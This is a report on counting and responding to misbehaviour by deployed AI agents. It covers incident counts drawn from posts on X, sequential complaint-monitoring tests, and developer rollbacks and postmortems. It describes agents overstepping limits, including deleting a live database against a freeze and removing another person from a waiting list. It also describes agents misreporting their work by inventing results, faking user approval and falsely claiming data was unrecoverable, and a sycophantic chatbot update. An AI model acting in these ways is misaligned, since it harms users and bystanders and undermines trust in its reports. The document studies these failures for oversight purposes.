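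Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledged that ordinary failings, such as misreading an instruction or not foreseeing its consequences, could explain the more severe losses better than scheming. This distinction would matter less to a defect investigator, because the 1975 wheels ruling let the government make its initial case without explaining the failures. The Observatory's scoring deliberately penalises ordinary errors, so it probably discards some reports that a defect investigator would want to keep.

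The incident that scored 8 was reported by someone who was not using the agent. The agent had submitted code to matplotlib, a widely used Python library, and after a maintainer rejected it, the agent published a blog post attacking him. The maintainer wrote about the incident on his own blog. The agent's owner later shared its instructions, which did not tell it to do anything like this.

People other than the user may never find out that an agent harmed them. Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026) reports that an Australian gym member's OpenClaw agent removed another member from the waiting list for a popular class to get its user a place. The agent apologised to its user but could not put the other member back on the list. That member could have noticed the removal without knowing that an agent was responsible.

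### Why incidents rose from 65 to 319

The Observatory counted almost five times as many incidents in the last 32 days of the study as in the first 32.

| | 12 October–12 November 2025 | 9 February–12 March 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts mentioning AI with a negative reaction | 151,683 | 192,479 | 1.3-fold |
| Posts that passed the first screen | 31,159 | 53,449 | 1.7-fold |
| Incidents | 65 | 319 | 4.9-fold |

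If the underlying rate had not changed, a rise this large would be expected by chance far less than once in a billion tries. People talking more about AI can't explain all of the rise, because incidents grew much faster than either kind of post. The researchers fitted a trend to the daily counts and found that incidents grew by about 47% a month, or about 27% after allowing for the growth in both kinds of post. They scored all the posts with the same model, so a change of scorer can't explain the rise.

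These comparisons correct for the amount of discussion, but not for exposure (how much people used agents) or the reporting rate (here, the share of cases they posted with convincing evidence). The table shows what a 4.9-fold rise in incidents would imply under different invented assumptions about exposure and the reporting rate.

| Growth in agent use | Growth in the share posted with convincing evidence | Implied change in misbehaviour per use |
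|---|---|---|
| None | 1.7-fold | 2.9-fold rise |
| 2-fold | 1.7-fold | 1.4-fold rise |
| 3-fold | 1.7-fold | Almost none |
| 2-fold | 3-fold | Fall of about a fifth |

Agent use almost certainly grew. OpenClaw came out in November 2025, and during the study OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all released models better suited to running agents. The newer agents also had access to more of their users' files and accounts, so they had more opportunities to do damage in each session.

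The evidence that people posted may also have improved. The share of screened posts that scored 5 or more rose from 0.2% to 0.6%. Either more serious misbehaviour or a shift from chatbots to agents could have caused this. A coding agent leaves a record of its commands, and a screenshot of the command that deleted a folder is much more convincing than a user's argument that a chatbot's words were deceitful. The story of the deleted inbox also went viral during the last month and may have prompted other users to post their own cases, as news of the Toyota crash did with car owners. Merging duplicates removes repeated accounts of the inbox incident but not these extra reports.

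The rise is therefore good evidence that users were encountering and documenting more misbehaviour in total, but we can infer little from it about whether a typical agent had become more likely to misbehave on a given task. Shaffer Shane and colleagues took a similar view in their discussion, listing more capable models, wider use, changes in reporting and changes in the models' tendencies as possible causes.

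### The figures for July 2026

The Observatory recorded 306 incidents in July 2026, up from 158 in June. It recorded 338 in the 30 days to 7 August, or 11.3 a day, passing the previous peak of 10.5 a day in March. These figures come from a report the Centre published on 28 August, which the Chinese technology site IT之家 covered in *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026).

Incidents nearly doubled from June to July, which news coverage emphasised, but June was unusually quiet, with about five incidents a day, half the rate in March. July's rate of 9.9 a day was almost the same as the 10.0 a day at the end of the original study. If incidents had kept growing by 47% a month, July would have had about 1,900 incidents. The August record of 11.3 a day could be due to chance, since it is only 23 more incidents over 30 days than a rate of 10.5 a day would give.

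Agent use probably grew from March to July, so a flat count over those months would mean that fewer incidents were posted per use. Agents may have become more reliable, or users may have stopped posting about failures that no longer surprised them, and the count can't distinguish between these explanations.

The Observatory had identified 1,664 incidents by 9 August. IT之家's headline dates all of them to 2026, though its text gives no starting date for the count. Eastern Eye also reports more than 1,600 incidents in 2026. Most of the incidents had caused no significant harm, but a growing proportion were rated as more severe because of the degree of deception or misalignment involved, including cases where agents faked their users' approval for an action.

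### Collections built from news reports

Older collections of AI incidents rely mostly on the press. The AI Incident Database, which anyone can search and submit reports to, covers all kinds of harm involving AI and had reached incident number 1,697 by September 2026. In that incident, a police officer used a licence-plate reader to track a woman he was seeing and her other partners. The officer misused a tool that worked, so no AI system misbehaved.

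The database added 148 incidents between May and July 2026, less than half the number the Observatory found in July alone. Atherton (2026) warned in *AI Incident Roundup* that clusters in the database reflect what its editors had researched, not how often each harm occurred. Shaffer Shane and colleagues found that the database contained only a small fraction of their incidents. The likely reasons they gave were the technical nature of most cases and the lack of measurable harm and a human story. Entries based on news reports can also take weeks or months to appear, whereas a search of X could in principle find a post within minutes.

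But a news report usually has a named source, and the journalist may have asked the company for comment. Both collections include the wiping of the course platform, and the developer's long account in the database contains far more detail about what went wrong than a screenshot could.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, runs a larger monitor that uses software to compile incidents and hazards from news articles. It listed about 18,712 of them in autumn 2026. The OECD also reports incidents as a share of all AI news, and that share had fallen even though incidents seemed to be getting more attention. Using a share corrects for the growth of AI coverage, much as the Observatory's comparison with negative posts does, but the result still depends on what editors chose to publish.

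The monitor also shows why totals from different collections aren't comparable. The OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026) is a single entry, with an AI-written summary, covering the more than 300 incidents in the Observatory's July figures.

MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot that compared eight language models with two expert reviewers at classifying reports from the AI Incident Database. Better classification would make the database easier to analyse, but the database would still omit incidents that the press never reported.

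### What posts on X leave out

Most of the people who reported the 2026 incidents were software developers using AI at work. They are good witnesses because they use agents heavily and can recognise when one behaves oddly. But an agent that handles shopping, medical appointments or office paperwork could fail often without appearing much in the Observatory's data. Many professionals also can't post screenshots of confidential work. Shaffer Shane and colleagues hoped to add other sources, such as Reddit and the code-sharing site GitHub.

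Users can only post about behaviour they notice, so searching their posts for covert behaviour mostly finds failed attempts at concealment. The researchers found no clear case of a model whose written reasoning misrepresented its real reasons. They thought such cases might be too subtle for users to spot.

Screenshots are easy to fake or crop. Shared chat links are much harder to alter, but they usually show a conversation rather than an agent's work on a user's computer. The scoring model can assess how plausible an image is but can't confirm that it is genuine. ODI's screeners can phone an owner and inspect the car, while the Observatory's researchers looked into the background of only some incidents.

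In several cases, the evidence about motive was the agent's own explanation. One coding agent invented results to make a bug look fixed, then wrote that it had done this "so you'd stop being angry". A language model can produce a plausible explanation whether or not it describes the actual cause, so the invented results are better evidence than the explanation. For incidents that relied on a model's written reasoning, the researchers likewise advised giving more weight to what the model did.

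The developer's logs could settle many of these doubts, since they might show the full session, the model version and whether other users had the same problem. But outsiders see only what the company releases. In September 2026, OpenAI published its first reports under a new disclosure framework, covering six incidents (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). Outsiders cannot tell from six reports how many similar cases the company had found or how many sessions it had searched.

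The Observatory also has no exposure data, such as the number of people on X who use each agent. It can therefore identify a type of failure worth investigating, but not which agent fails most often.

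## A statistical alarm for incoming reports

Unlike the Loss of Control Observatory, a developer knows how much people use its agents. It can count the sessions each release handled and check whether one release draws a larger share of complaints than its share of sessions. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to test this as reports arrive.

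The researchers designed the method to detect discrimination, for example by a lender that wrongly denies loans to one racial group more often than to others. Their groups are mostly groups of people, but a group can be anything that the tester can identify in both the reports and the records of use. They also suggest batches of a medicine. For an AI agent, a group could be all the sessions in which one release handled one kind of task.

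### From reports to risk

The test checks whether a group's long-run share of reports, q, is more than β times its share of all use, s, where the tester chooses β. If β is 2, a group with 5% of sessions counts as over-represented when q is above 10%.

Over-representation could mean that the group suffers more harm or only that it complains more. The report-to-incidence ratio, which is the number of reports divided by the number of harmful incidents, links the two. It equals the reporting rate if every report is true, but false reports raise it. Write ρ for the ratio among all users and ρG for the ratio in the group. The group's relative risk is its rate of harm divided by the rate among all users. Then

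q/s = (group's reports per session) ÷ (all users' reports per session)

= (ρG × group's rate of harm) ÷ (ρ × all users' rate of harm) = (ρG/ρ) × relative risk.

If q is at least βs and ρG is at most bρ, the relative risk is at least β/b. For example, a group with 1.75 times its share of reports, whose members over-report by at most 25%, has a relative risk of at least 1.75/1.25 = 1.4.

The tester has to assume a value for b because it can't be estimated from the reports alone. If a group might complain twice as readily as everyone else, then seeing twice its expected share of reports is not evidence of extra harm.

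### Why repeated checks cause false alarms

Suppose that 10% of complaints concern one release in the long run. An analyst raises an alarm whenever the release's complaint count reaches a level that chance would produce less than 5% of the time. A single check has at most a 5% chance of a false alarm. But an analyst who checks after every complaint has about a 9% chance of a false alarm within the first 20 complaints, because each check is another opportunity for random variation to trigger one.

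The risk of a false alarm grows with each check. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* that an analyst who applies an ordinary significance test continuously is certain to get a false alarm eventually. Watching several groups raises the risk further, because each group has its own chance of a false alarm.

Checking once, on a date fixed in advance, would avoid the first problem, but a serious fault could then continue until that date.

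### The count test and the betting test

Dai and colleagues offer two tests that can be run after every report. In both, t is the number of reports so far, k is the number of groups, and α is the largest acceptable chance of ever raising a false alarm.

The first test counts the reports about a group and raises an alarm when the count reaches

βst + C√(2.07 t ln(k(2 + log₂ t)²/α)).

The first term, βst, is the highest number of reports expected on average if the group is not over-represented. The second term allows for chance variation. It grows more slowly than t, so the count for an over-represented group will eventually exceed the two terms combined. With C = 1/2, the guarantee against false alarms holds for any number of reports. Setting C to √(βs(1 − βs)) usually makes the test faster, but the guarantee is then only approximate when there are few reports, so the researchers also required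 a minimum number of reports before raising an alarm.

The second test imitates a gambler who bets that the group is over-represented. The gambler starts with a stake of 1 and multiplies it after each report by

1 + λ(x − βs),

where x is 1 if the report concerns the group and 0 if it does not. The size of the bet, λ, is between 0 and 1, and the gambler must choose it before seeing the report. The alarm goes off when the stake reaches k/α.

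If the group's true share of reports is no more than βs, the average multiplier is at most 1, so no betting strategy makes money on average. Ville's inequality then limits the chance that the stake ever reaches 200 to at most one in 200, however long the game lasts. The algorithm adjusts λ after each report and is designed to do nearly as well as the best fixed bet would have done.

Both tests correct for the number of groups by dividing α equally among them. With 20 groups and α = 0.1, each group gets a 0.5% chance of a false alarm, which is why the stake has to reach 200.

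The count test with C = 1/2 and the betting test each have at most an α chance of ever flagging a group that is not over-represented. If any group is over-represented, both tests will eventually flag some group. These guarantees concern shares of reports, so any conclusion about harm still depends on b.

### Vaccine reports and mortgage refusals

The researchers tried the tests on reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after Covid-19 vaccination. They took the reports in the order they reached VAERS, the US database of vaccine side effects, and divided vaccinated people into 29 groups by age and sex. They used β = 2 and α = 0.1. The table shows how many reports each test needed to flag each of two groups, and the date in 2021 when it would have done so.

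| Test | Men aged 18–29 | Males aged 12–17 |
|---|---|---|
| Count test, C = √(βs(1 − βs)) | 34 reports (22 February) | 256 reports (10 May) |
| Betting test | 61 reports (23 March) | 241 reports (8 May) |
| Count test, C = 1/2 | 69 reports (28 March) | 530 reports (30 May) |

All three tests flagged men aged 18 to 29 first. Regulators did not authorise a vaccine for ages 12 to 15 until May, which helps explain why the tests flagged the younger group later.

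The result is less impressive as an example of early detection, because the researchers already knew which side effect to look for. In early 2021, doctors would first have had to suspect myocarditis from individual cases. The speed of detection also depended on the order of the reports. When the researchers shuffled the reports into 100 random orders, the betting test had flagged a group by the 100th report in about 80 of them, and the count test with C = 1/2 had done so in about 20.

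For a harder task, the researchers simulated complaints from 183,000 people whom three large US lenders had refused mortgages in 2019. They checked 115 groups, defined by race, sex and age, for ones in which applicants with healthy finances were refused unusually often. When applicants with healthier finances were more likely to complain, the betting test needed an average of 638 reports to flag its first group at β = 1.2, and about 16,400 at β = 1.8. At β = 1.8, the count test with C = 1/2 flagged nothing within 40,000 reports in any of 100 runs.

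The researchers also simulated the opposite pattern, in which people with worse finances complained more. One group's report-to-incidence ratio was then 2.7 times the average, so even at β = 1.8 the guaranteed relative risk was only 0.67, which is not evidence of extra harm. The first groups that the betting test flagged had a high relative risk, averaging 1.76, but a tester would have needed the full data to know that.

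### An invented example with an AI agent

Suppose a developer has four releases of an agent in use, each handling five kinds of task, which makes 20 groups. The newest release's file-management sessions make up 5% of all sessions but account for 25% of complaints. The developer sets β = 2 and α = 0.1, so βs = 2 × 0.05 = 0.1.

At a fixed bet of 1, each complaint about this group multiplies the stake by 1.9, and every other complaint multiplies it by 0.9. The logarithm of the stake therefore rises by an average of

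0.25 × ln 1.9 + 0.75 × ln 0.9 = 0.0814

per complaint. It has to reach ln 200, or 5.30, which takes about 65 complaints, some 16 of them about the group. The count test with C = 1/2 needs about 230.

If the group over-reports by at most 25%, b is 1.25 and the relative risk is at least 1.6. The developer can then rerun the test on the same complaints with a higher β to see how bad the problem is. Dai and colleagues show that rerunning the test this way is statistically valid, and they recommend starting with a low β.

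| β | Complaints needed, betting test | Complaints needed, count test (C = 1/2) | Minimum relative risk if b = 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 65 | 230 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 160 | 520 | 2.4 |
| 4 | 720 | 2,160 | 3.2 |

The betting figures assume the best fixed bet, which nobody would know in advance. The published algorithm has to learn how much to bet, so it would usually take longer, especially at β = 4, where the excess is small.

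Watching more groups only slightly increases the number of complaints needed to raise an alarm. With 2,000 groups instead of 20, the betting test would need about 120 complaints to flag the same group at β = 2. The number rises much more when the faulty group is small. If the group had 0.5% of sessions and 2.5% of complaints, it would be just as over-represented, but the test would need about 720 complaints.

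### Where the assumptions could fail

The developer first needs an accurate share of use for each group. If file management really made up 12.5% of sessions in the example, its 25% of complaints would be exactly twice its share, and an alarm would be false. Counting actions instead of sessions could also give a very different share, since an agent that reorganises a folder may take hundreds of actions in one session, each with a chance of error. Shares also change as users move to a new release, so the developer would have to keep updating them.

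Reporting habits can differ by more than the developer assumed. If people were a little over six times as likely to report a failure in this group as elsewhere, that alone would account for its 25% of complaints. News coverage of one deleted folder might raise reporting that much, and so might the release itself. Dai, Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *Three Years of r/ChatGPT*, studied 137,154 posts on a Reddit forum about OpenAI's chatbot. In the week after OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, the forum had about 700 posts a day, compared with an average of 125 over three years. At least 27% of that week's posts contained complaints of three kinds, including complaints about losing an older model. Users who dislike a change can make a new release look over-represented in complaints even if it follows every instruction.

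The tests also assume that reports are independent of each other, but real feedback often isn't. *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (Dai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined comments on a tool that writes notes of medical appointments. Only 55 of the tool's 470 physicians sent comments, and one of them sent 151 of the 467 comments. One cluster of complaints, about sleep medicine, seemed to come mainly from a single specialist. An alarm that grouped reports by medical specialty could have flagged sleep medicine because of that one person.

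People could set off the alarm deliberately. In the agent example, nine complaints in a row about one group would set off the betting test at a fixed bet of 1 if they came at the start, and six would set off the count test. A competitor or an angry online community could easily send that many. The developer could count only one report per user, or check each report against the session log before counting it. Checking would remove most invented incidents, but it would also let the developer decide which complaints count.

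A fault that appears late is harder to detect, because the count test uses the whole history. Suppose the group had drawn its normal 5% of the first 1,000 complaints before rising to 25%. The count test would need about another 1,030 complaints to flag it, instead of 230. The developer can avoid most of this delay by treating each release as a new group and starting its count from zero, but would then have to reserve part of α for releases that don't exist yet.

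Someone also has to choose the groups in advance. If an agent loses track of instructions in long conversations, grouping by release and task could scatter the complaints across several groups, much as NHTSA's headings scattered those about GM's ignition switch. Zhou and colleagues have a betting test that lets an auditor choose new groups along the way and sometimes reaches a conclusion after as few as 20 observations. But it uses test cases that the auditor selects and scores, not complaints. A developer could use it as a second step, after using complaints to decide where to look.

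The tests also don't account for severity, unlike ODI's risk matrix. A report of a deleted database counts the same as one about a badly worded email. A developer could run a separate test on severe reports, but a single credible report of a catastrophic failure should prompt an investigation even if no threshold has been reached.

### Faults that affect everyone

If an update doubled the rate of misbehaviour in all 20 groups, complaints would probably double too, but each group's share would stay the same. The test would raise no alarm, because it only compares groups with each other.

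The test can miss a widely used release for a similar reason. At β = 2, a group with half of all sessions would need more than 100% of the complaints to count as over-represented, so the test could never flag a release that handled half or more of all sessions, however badly it behaved. A lower β would help, but a release that handled every session still could not be over-represented.

A developer would need a second alarm that compares complaints per session with the rate in an earlier period, as Kakde and Chaudhuri's score did for complaints about one car model. In the r/ChatGPT study, Dai, Garcia and their co-authors compared a topic's share of posts with its past share, using tests that also allow constant checking. When run on old posts, their system raised an alert on 29 October 2024 about the growing number of people using ChatGPT for therapy. The researchers chose that topic knowing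 it had become important, and the system's earliest version of the topic produced no alert. They also had no usage data, so the alert showed a change in what people posted about but not in how often anyone was harmed.

*Post-Audit Mirage* (2026) describes a monitor that estimates the rate of harm in each group directly, so it could detect a fault that affected every group equally. But the monitor requires a record of whether each session in its sample caused harm, and users' complaints cannot provide that.

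Developers can also avoid the problem by releasing an update to a random subset of users first, so that a fault in the update makes those users over-represented in the reports.

### How drug regulators handle the same problem

Drug regulators often don't know how many people take a medicine, so analysts take the share of a drug's reports that mention a particular side effect and divide it by the same share for other drugs. *Cardiovascular Safety Landscape of ADT in Prostate Cancer Treatment* uses common thresholds for a signal: a ratio of at least 2, at least three reports, and a chi-squared statistic of at least 4, which measures how unlikely the result would be by chance. It notes that no standard is universally accepted.

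An outsider could use this method on AI agents without usage figures. If 30% of complaints about one agent described deleted files, compared with 10% for other agents, the ratio would be 3. But an agent that failed twice as often as others in every way would have a ratio of 1 for every kind of failure. A very common complaint can also hide others by raising the number that analysts expect, a problem that *Age-stratified safety signal mining of ADHD medications in pediatric populations* calls masking.

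When the US Food and Drug Administration has medical records as well as reports, it often uses a sequential test called MaxSPRT, which compares the number of side effects with the number expected and corrects for repeated checks. In *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance*, Schuemie, Bu and colleagues (2022) tested how well this correction works. They used 93 conditions that experts believed a swine flu vaccine did not cause, such as a bruised toe, so any alarm about them would be false. They compared vaccinated people with patients from the year before, checked the data monthly for nine months, and aimed for a false-alarm rate of 5%.

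| Corrections applied | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|
| None | 28.0% |
| Repeated checks only | 18.3% |
| Differences between the groups only | 10.8% |
| Both | 5.4% |

Most of the false alarms came from differences between the two groups of patients rather than from repeated checks. A second design compared each person with themselves at other times, and its false-alarm rate was close to 5% even without corrections.

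The betting test corrects only for repeated checks and the number of groups, so a developer has to guess a value of b that accounts for everything else. Complaints that should not depend on which release of an agent someone used, such as those about billing, could inform that guess. If one release's users also sent twice their share of billing complaints, they were probably more inclined to complain in general.

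### Who would run the alarm

The statistics are part of a wider proposal. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) calls for schemes in which people affected by a particular AI system report their experiences, the organiser combines the reports over time to find patterns, and certain patterns lead to action, such as a rollback to an earlier version. NHTSA's handling of owner complaints broadly fits. The researchers knew of no such scheme in mainstream use for AI. They excluded the AI Incident Database because it collects separate news events about any AI system, which reveal little about how one system behaves.

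To show why combining reports matters, the researchers compare VAERS with the complaint database of the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. The bureau sends each complaint to the bank concerned, which must respond. Individual customers get answers, but the researchers knew of no enforcement action or legislation prompted by patterns across complaints, although academics had found worrying patterns. Officials who monitor VAERS, by contrast, look for side effects that people report unusually often, and have discovered several that way.

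A developer that ran its own scheme would know when each release went out and could withdraw a faulty one immediately, but it could also ignore the results or keep them private. An organisation that buys an AI system, such as a hospital, can change how its staff use it and press the supplier for repairs. An outside body is more independent but has little information beyond the reports. It could not run the over-representation test on an agent's releases unless the developer disclosed what share of the agent's use each release accounted for. Many outside auditors have also closed when their funding ran out.

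Too few people may report. Physicians commented on 0.9% of the appointments in the medical-notes study, even though they could do so inside the app. At that rate, the agent in the invented example would need about 7,000 sessions to produce 65 reports. A popular agent would reach that number quickly, but a specialised one could take months.

Even good evidence may not change what a company does. In 2020 and 2021, the non-profit Mozilla collected reports from YouTube users through a browser extension and found that the site's recommendations accounted for a disproportionate share of the videos they regretted watching. YouTube responded publicly but never disclosed whether it had changed its algorithm as a result.

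## AI products withdrawn or repaired after users complained

Some AI developers have been more open than YouTube, publishing accounts of what users reported, what went wrong and how they fixed it. In several cases they rolled the product back to an earlier version. A rollback is the closest counterpart to a vehicle recall, but the developer alone decides on it and users don't have to bring anything in.

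### ChatGPT's flattering update

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the default model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, reinforced their doubts and anger, and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). This counts as misbehaviour because OpenAI's published rules for its models discourage such flattery, though ChatGPT was mainly answering questions, not acting as an agent.

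OpenAI trains its models partly by scoring their answers and making high-scoring answers more likely. For this update it added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour answers that agree with the user. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had each looked beneficial alone but had together weakened the main score, which had limited flattery.

Before release, OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-release test for flattery. OpenAI released the update because of the trial users' response, and later called this the wrong decision.

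The trial was poorly suited to catching this fault because it measured success partly by thumbs-up ratings, and OpenAI had just trained the model to get more of them. Users who enjoy compliments also have little reason to complain. Once everyone had the update, however, people publicly reported that ChatGPT was supporting delusions and destructive ideas, according to VentureBeat (2025).

OpenAI began releasing the GPT‑4o update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, the company had concluded from early usage and user feedback that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the model's system prompt to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began a rollback that took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

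The software developer Simon Willison called OpenAI's first statement "relatively thin". Willison (2025) preferred the longer account of 2 May, which he compared to a good postmortem, the report engineers write after a service fails. Neither statement gives the number of complaints.

OpenAI also promised to hold back updates over problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even if trial results looked good. It said it would add tests for flattery, let volunteers try some updates early, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations.

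### Three bugs in Claude

Anthropic took longer to respond when users of its Claude models began reporting worse answers in early August 2025. At first it could not distinguish these reports from the usual variation in feedback. It began investigating in late August, after the reports continued and became more frequent. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traces the worse answers to bugs in the systems that ran the models.

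| Bug | Began | What went wrong | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing error | 5 August | Some requests went to servers set up for much longer inputs | Fix deployed 4 September |
| Server misconfiguration | 25 August | Thai or Chinese characters appeared in English answers, or obvious errors in code | Rolled back 2 September |
| Compiler fault | 25 or 26 August | The software sometimes dropped the most probable next word | Rolled back 4 September for one model and 12 September for another |

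The routing error at first affected 0.8% of requests to one model, Claude Sonnet 4. On 29 August a routine change to how Anthropic spread requests among its servers made the error more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of the model's requests. About 30% of users of the coding agent Claude Code had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server.

Even at the initial rate, the fault could have affected many users. If 0.8% of messages were misrouted at random, someone who sent 45 messages would have about a 30% chance of having at least one misrouted. In practice, once a request had gone to the wrong server, the user's later messages tended to go there too. Some people therefore had a run of bad answers while others noticed nothing, so the reports seemed to contradict each other.

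Anthropic's tests missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The company's privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations, especially those that users had not submitted as feedback. Complaints jumped on 29 August, but Anthropic did not immediately connect them to that day's routing change. It said it had no clear way to link online reports to its recent changes.

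The over-representation test that Dai and colleagues proposed might have flagged the misrouted sessions if each complaint had identified the server that handled the session. But social media posts don't include that information, and even with it, someone would have had to think of grouping sessions by server.

Complaints did help Anthropic find another model affected by a bug. After a rollback removed the compiler fault from a small model, user reports about a larger one, Opus 3, matched the same bug, so Anthropic rolled back the change there too. The company's disclosures became more specific as it learned more. On 9 September, Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), a notice on its status page, described the affected share of Sonnet 4 requests as "a small percentage". The postmortem eight days later gave the 16% peak and the share of Claude Code users affected.

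### Claude Code in spring 2026

Claude Code users complained of another decline in March 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* again blames three overlapping changes.

On 4 March Anthropic reduced how much the agent reasoned by default, because long pauses could make the program look frozen. Users soon said the agent felt less intelligent. Anthropic first tried to make the setting easier to find, but most users kept the default, and the company reversed the change on 7 April.

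On 26 March Anthropic introduced a bug while trying to make idle sessions cheaper to resume. The program was supposed to delete the agent's old reasoning once, after an hour without activity. Instead, it deleted the reasoning at every turn for the rest of the session, so the agent kept working without a record of why it had chosen its earlier steps. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.

The last change, on 16 April, was an instruction to write no more than 25 words between tool calls. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no loss of quality. While investigating the complaints, Anthropic ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop, and removed the instruction on 20 April.

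Reviews by people and software, several kinds of automated test, and use by Anthropic's own staff had all failed to catch the bug in idle sessions. Two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. Anthropic said that more of its staff would use the same version as customers, and that it would introduce risky changes gradually.

Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline* that Anthropic's early messages had implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame. Some users cancelled their subscriptions. Anthropic published its account of the decline on 23 April and reset every subscriber's usage limits, partly because a bug had probably used them up too quickly. Dave Kennedy, who runs the security firm TrustedSec, welcomed the repairs but said that "a month to get this out is crummy".

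### Agents that deleted users' data

Replit responded to a single public complaint about its coding agent, which builds and runs software for users. In July 2025 the agent deleted the live database of SaaStr, a business community founded by Jason Lemkin. The database held 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 company profiles. Lemkin had told the agent to make no changes, and SaaStr counted eleven warnings in capital letters. The agent then falsely said the data could not be recovered. Fortune (2025) reported that Lemkin recovered it himself.

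Lemkin complained on X on 18 July. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, replied on 20 July that the deletion was "unacceptable and should never be possible". NDTV reports that he also promised a refund and a postmortem. Replit did not withdraw the agent. Over that weekend it began separating the development database from the live one, so that the agent's experiments could not damage live data. It also announced an easier way to restore deleted data and a mode in which users could plan with the agent without letting it change anything.

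These safeguards limited the damage the agent could do but did not make it more likely to follow instructions. SaaStr thought users would still have no reliable way to enforce a freeze on changes. However, separating the databases works even if the agent ignores instructions, so Replit could do this without first finding out why the agent had disobeyed.

OpenAI faced similar complaints in July 2026 about its coding agent, Codex. Ammon News' *OpenAI gives warning about potentially disastrous ChatGPT behaviour* (2026) quotes an engineer who lost a production database and an investor who lost almost all the files on his Mac. OpenAI had warned before release that the model involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, might make dangerous decisions on its own.

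OpenAI confirmed that its new model had deleted users' files but called the deletions rare and an honest mistake, according to Jucan's *OpenAI admite că noul său model mai șterge din greșeală fișierele utilizatorilor* (2026). They happened most often when users had given the agent control of their computer without turning on its protections. On 17 July, 24 Канал's *Будьте обрежені* (2026) reported that OpenAI was preparing a fix and advising users to restrict the agent's permissions immediately. Neither step took the model out of use. A defect investigator would probably regard users giving an agent full access as foreseeable, just as NHTSA regarded drivers not watching the road with Autopilot on as foreseeable.

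### Why users found what tests missed

Tests can miss a fault even when developers know what to look for, because they cover far fewer sessions than users run. If an agent wrongly deleted files in one session in 10,000, a developer that tested 1,000 sessions would have about a 90% chance of seeing no wrongful deletions. If users ran a million sessions a day, about 100 of them would involve wrongful deletions.

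A small general decline is also hard to detect. If a developer runs an unchanged model that solves 70% of tasks twice on a 500-task test, the second run will score at least three percentage points lower than the first about 15% of the time. With 5,000 tasks, this would happen less than 0.1% of the time. An instruction that lowers quality by three points could therefore pass a small test and still annoy people who use the agent all day.

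*Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) notes that an agent may pass a test once and fail it the next time with no change to the software. Many failures are visible only in the agent's sequence of actions, so a test of the final result would miss them. Developers have no widely accepted standard for how much testing is enough.

### How the speed compares with recalls

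Companies that publish postmortems have usually fixed something, and complaints that led nowhere don't result in one, so these cases probably make developers look more responsive than they are.

| Case | Trigger | First complaints to first repair | Who decided | What the company disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 2025 | Usage data and user feedback | Three days at most | OpenAI | Likely causes, failed checks and new launch rules |
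| Claude, 2025 | Persistent, increasing complaints | About four weeks | Anthropic | Causes, dates and some shares of requests and users affected |
| Claude Code, 2026 | Complaints of worse answers | About a month | Anthropic | Causes, dates and new controls |
| Replit, 2025 | One public complaint | About two days | Replit | The failure and new safeguards |

All these repairs were much faster than most recalls that follow an NHTSA investigation. ODI's target for a preliminary evaluation alone is 120 days, and Honda had issued no recall for its restart failures more than four years after ODI opened the case.

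Some of the difference is because the product is software. Tesla withdrew a test version of Full Self-Driving in less than a day. Waymo took 56 days from the first known school-bus violation to finish updating its cars, not much longer than the roughly seven weeks Anthropic took to undo all three changes to Claude Code.

A rollback also depends on knowing which change to undo. OpenAI could return to the previous GPT-4o before it fully understood the fault, because the flattery had clearly worsened with one update. Anthropic had to separate several faults that had begun at different times. A rollback doesn't help if the earlier version has the same fault. Marcus argues in *We must recall open-ended AI agents with internet access from the market* (2026) that all such agents should come off the market until companies can fix them, like a car with defective brakes. That would go further than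 most vehicle recalls, which leave cars on the road while their owners wait for a repair.

### The case for letting companies decide

A company can roll back an update on evidence that would not support a recall order. OpenAI did not have to prove that flattery created an unreasonable risk before withdrawing the update, and it could have released the update again if the withdrawal had been a mistake. The developer also has the logs, the earlier versions and the engineers who made the change. An outside investigator might need access to private conversations that even Anthropic's engineers could not freely read.

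Formal proceedings would also struggle to keep up with the pace of updates. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in about a year. If each rollback counted as an admission of a legal defect, companies might delay rollbacks or publish less about them. ARC similarly objected to calling its inflators defective. Customers can also press a company to act by leaving, as some Claude Code users did.

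Commercial pressure works best when a fault annoys paying customers. It is a weaker safeguard against flattery, since the users in OpenAI's trial liked the update. It is also weaker when an agent harms someone other than its user. A company may also respond faster to a complaint from a well-known entrepreneur than to the same complaint from someone with few followers.

### What a voluntary rollback lacks

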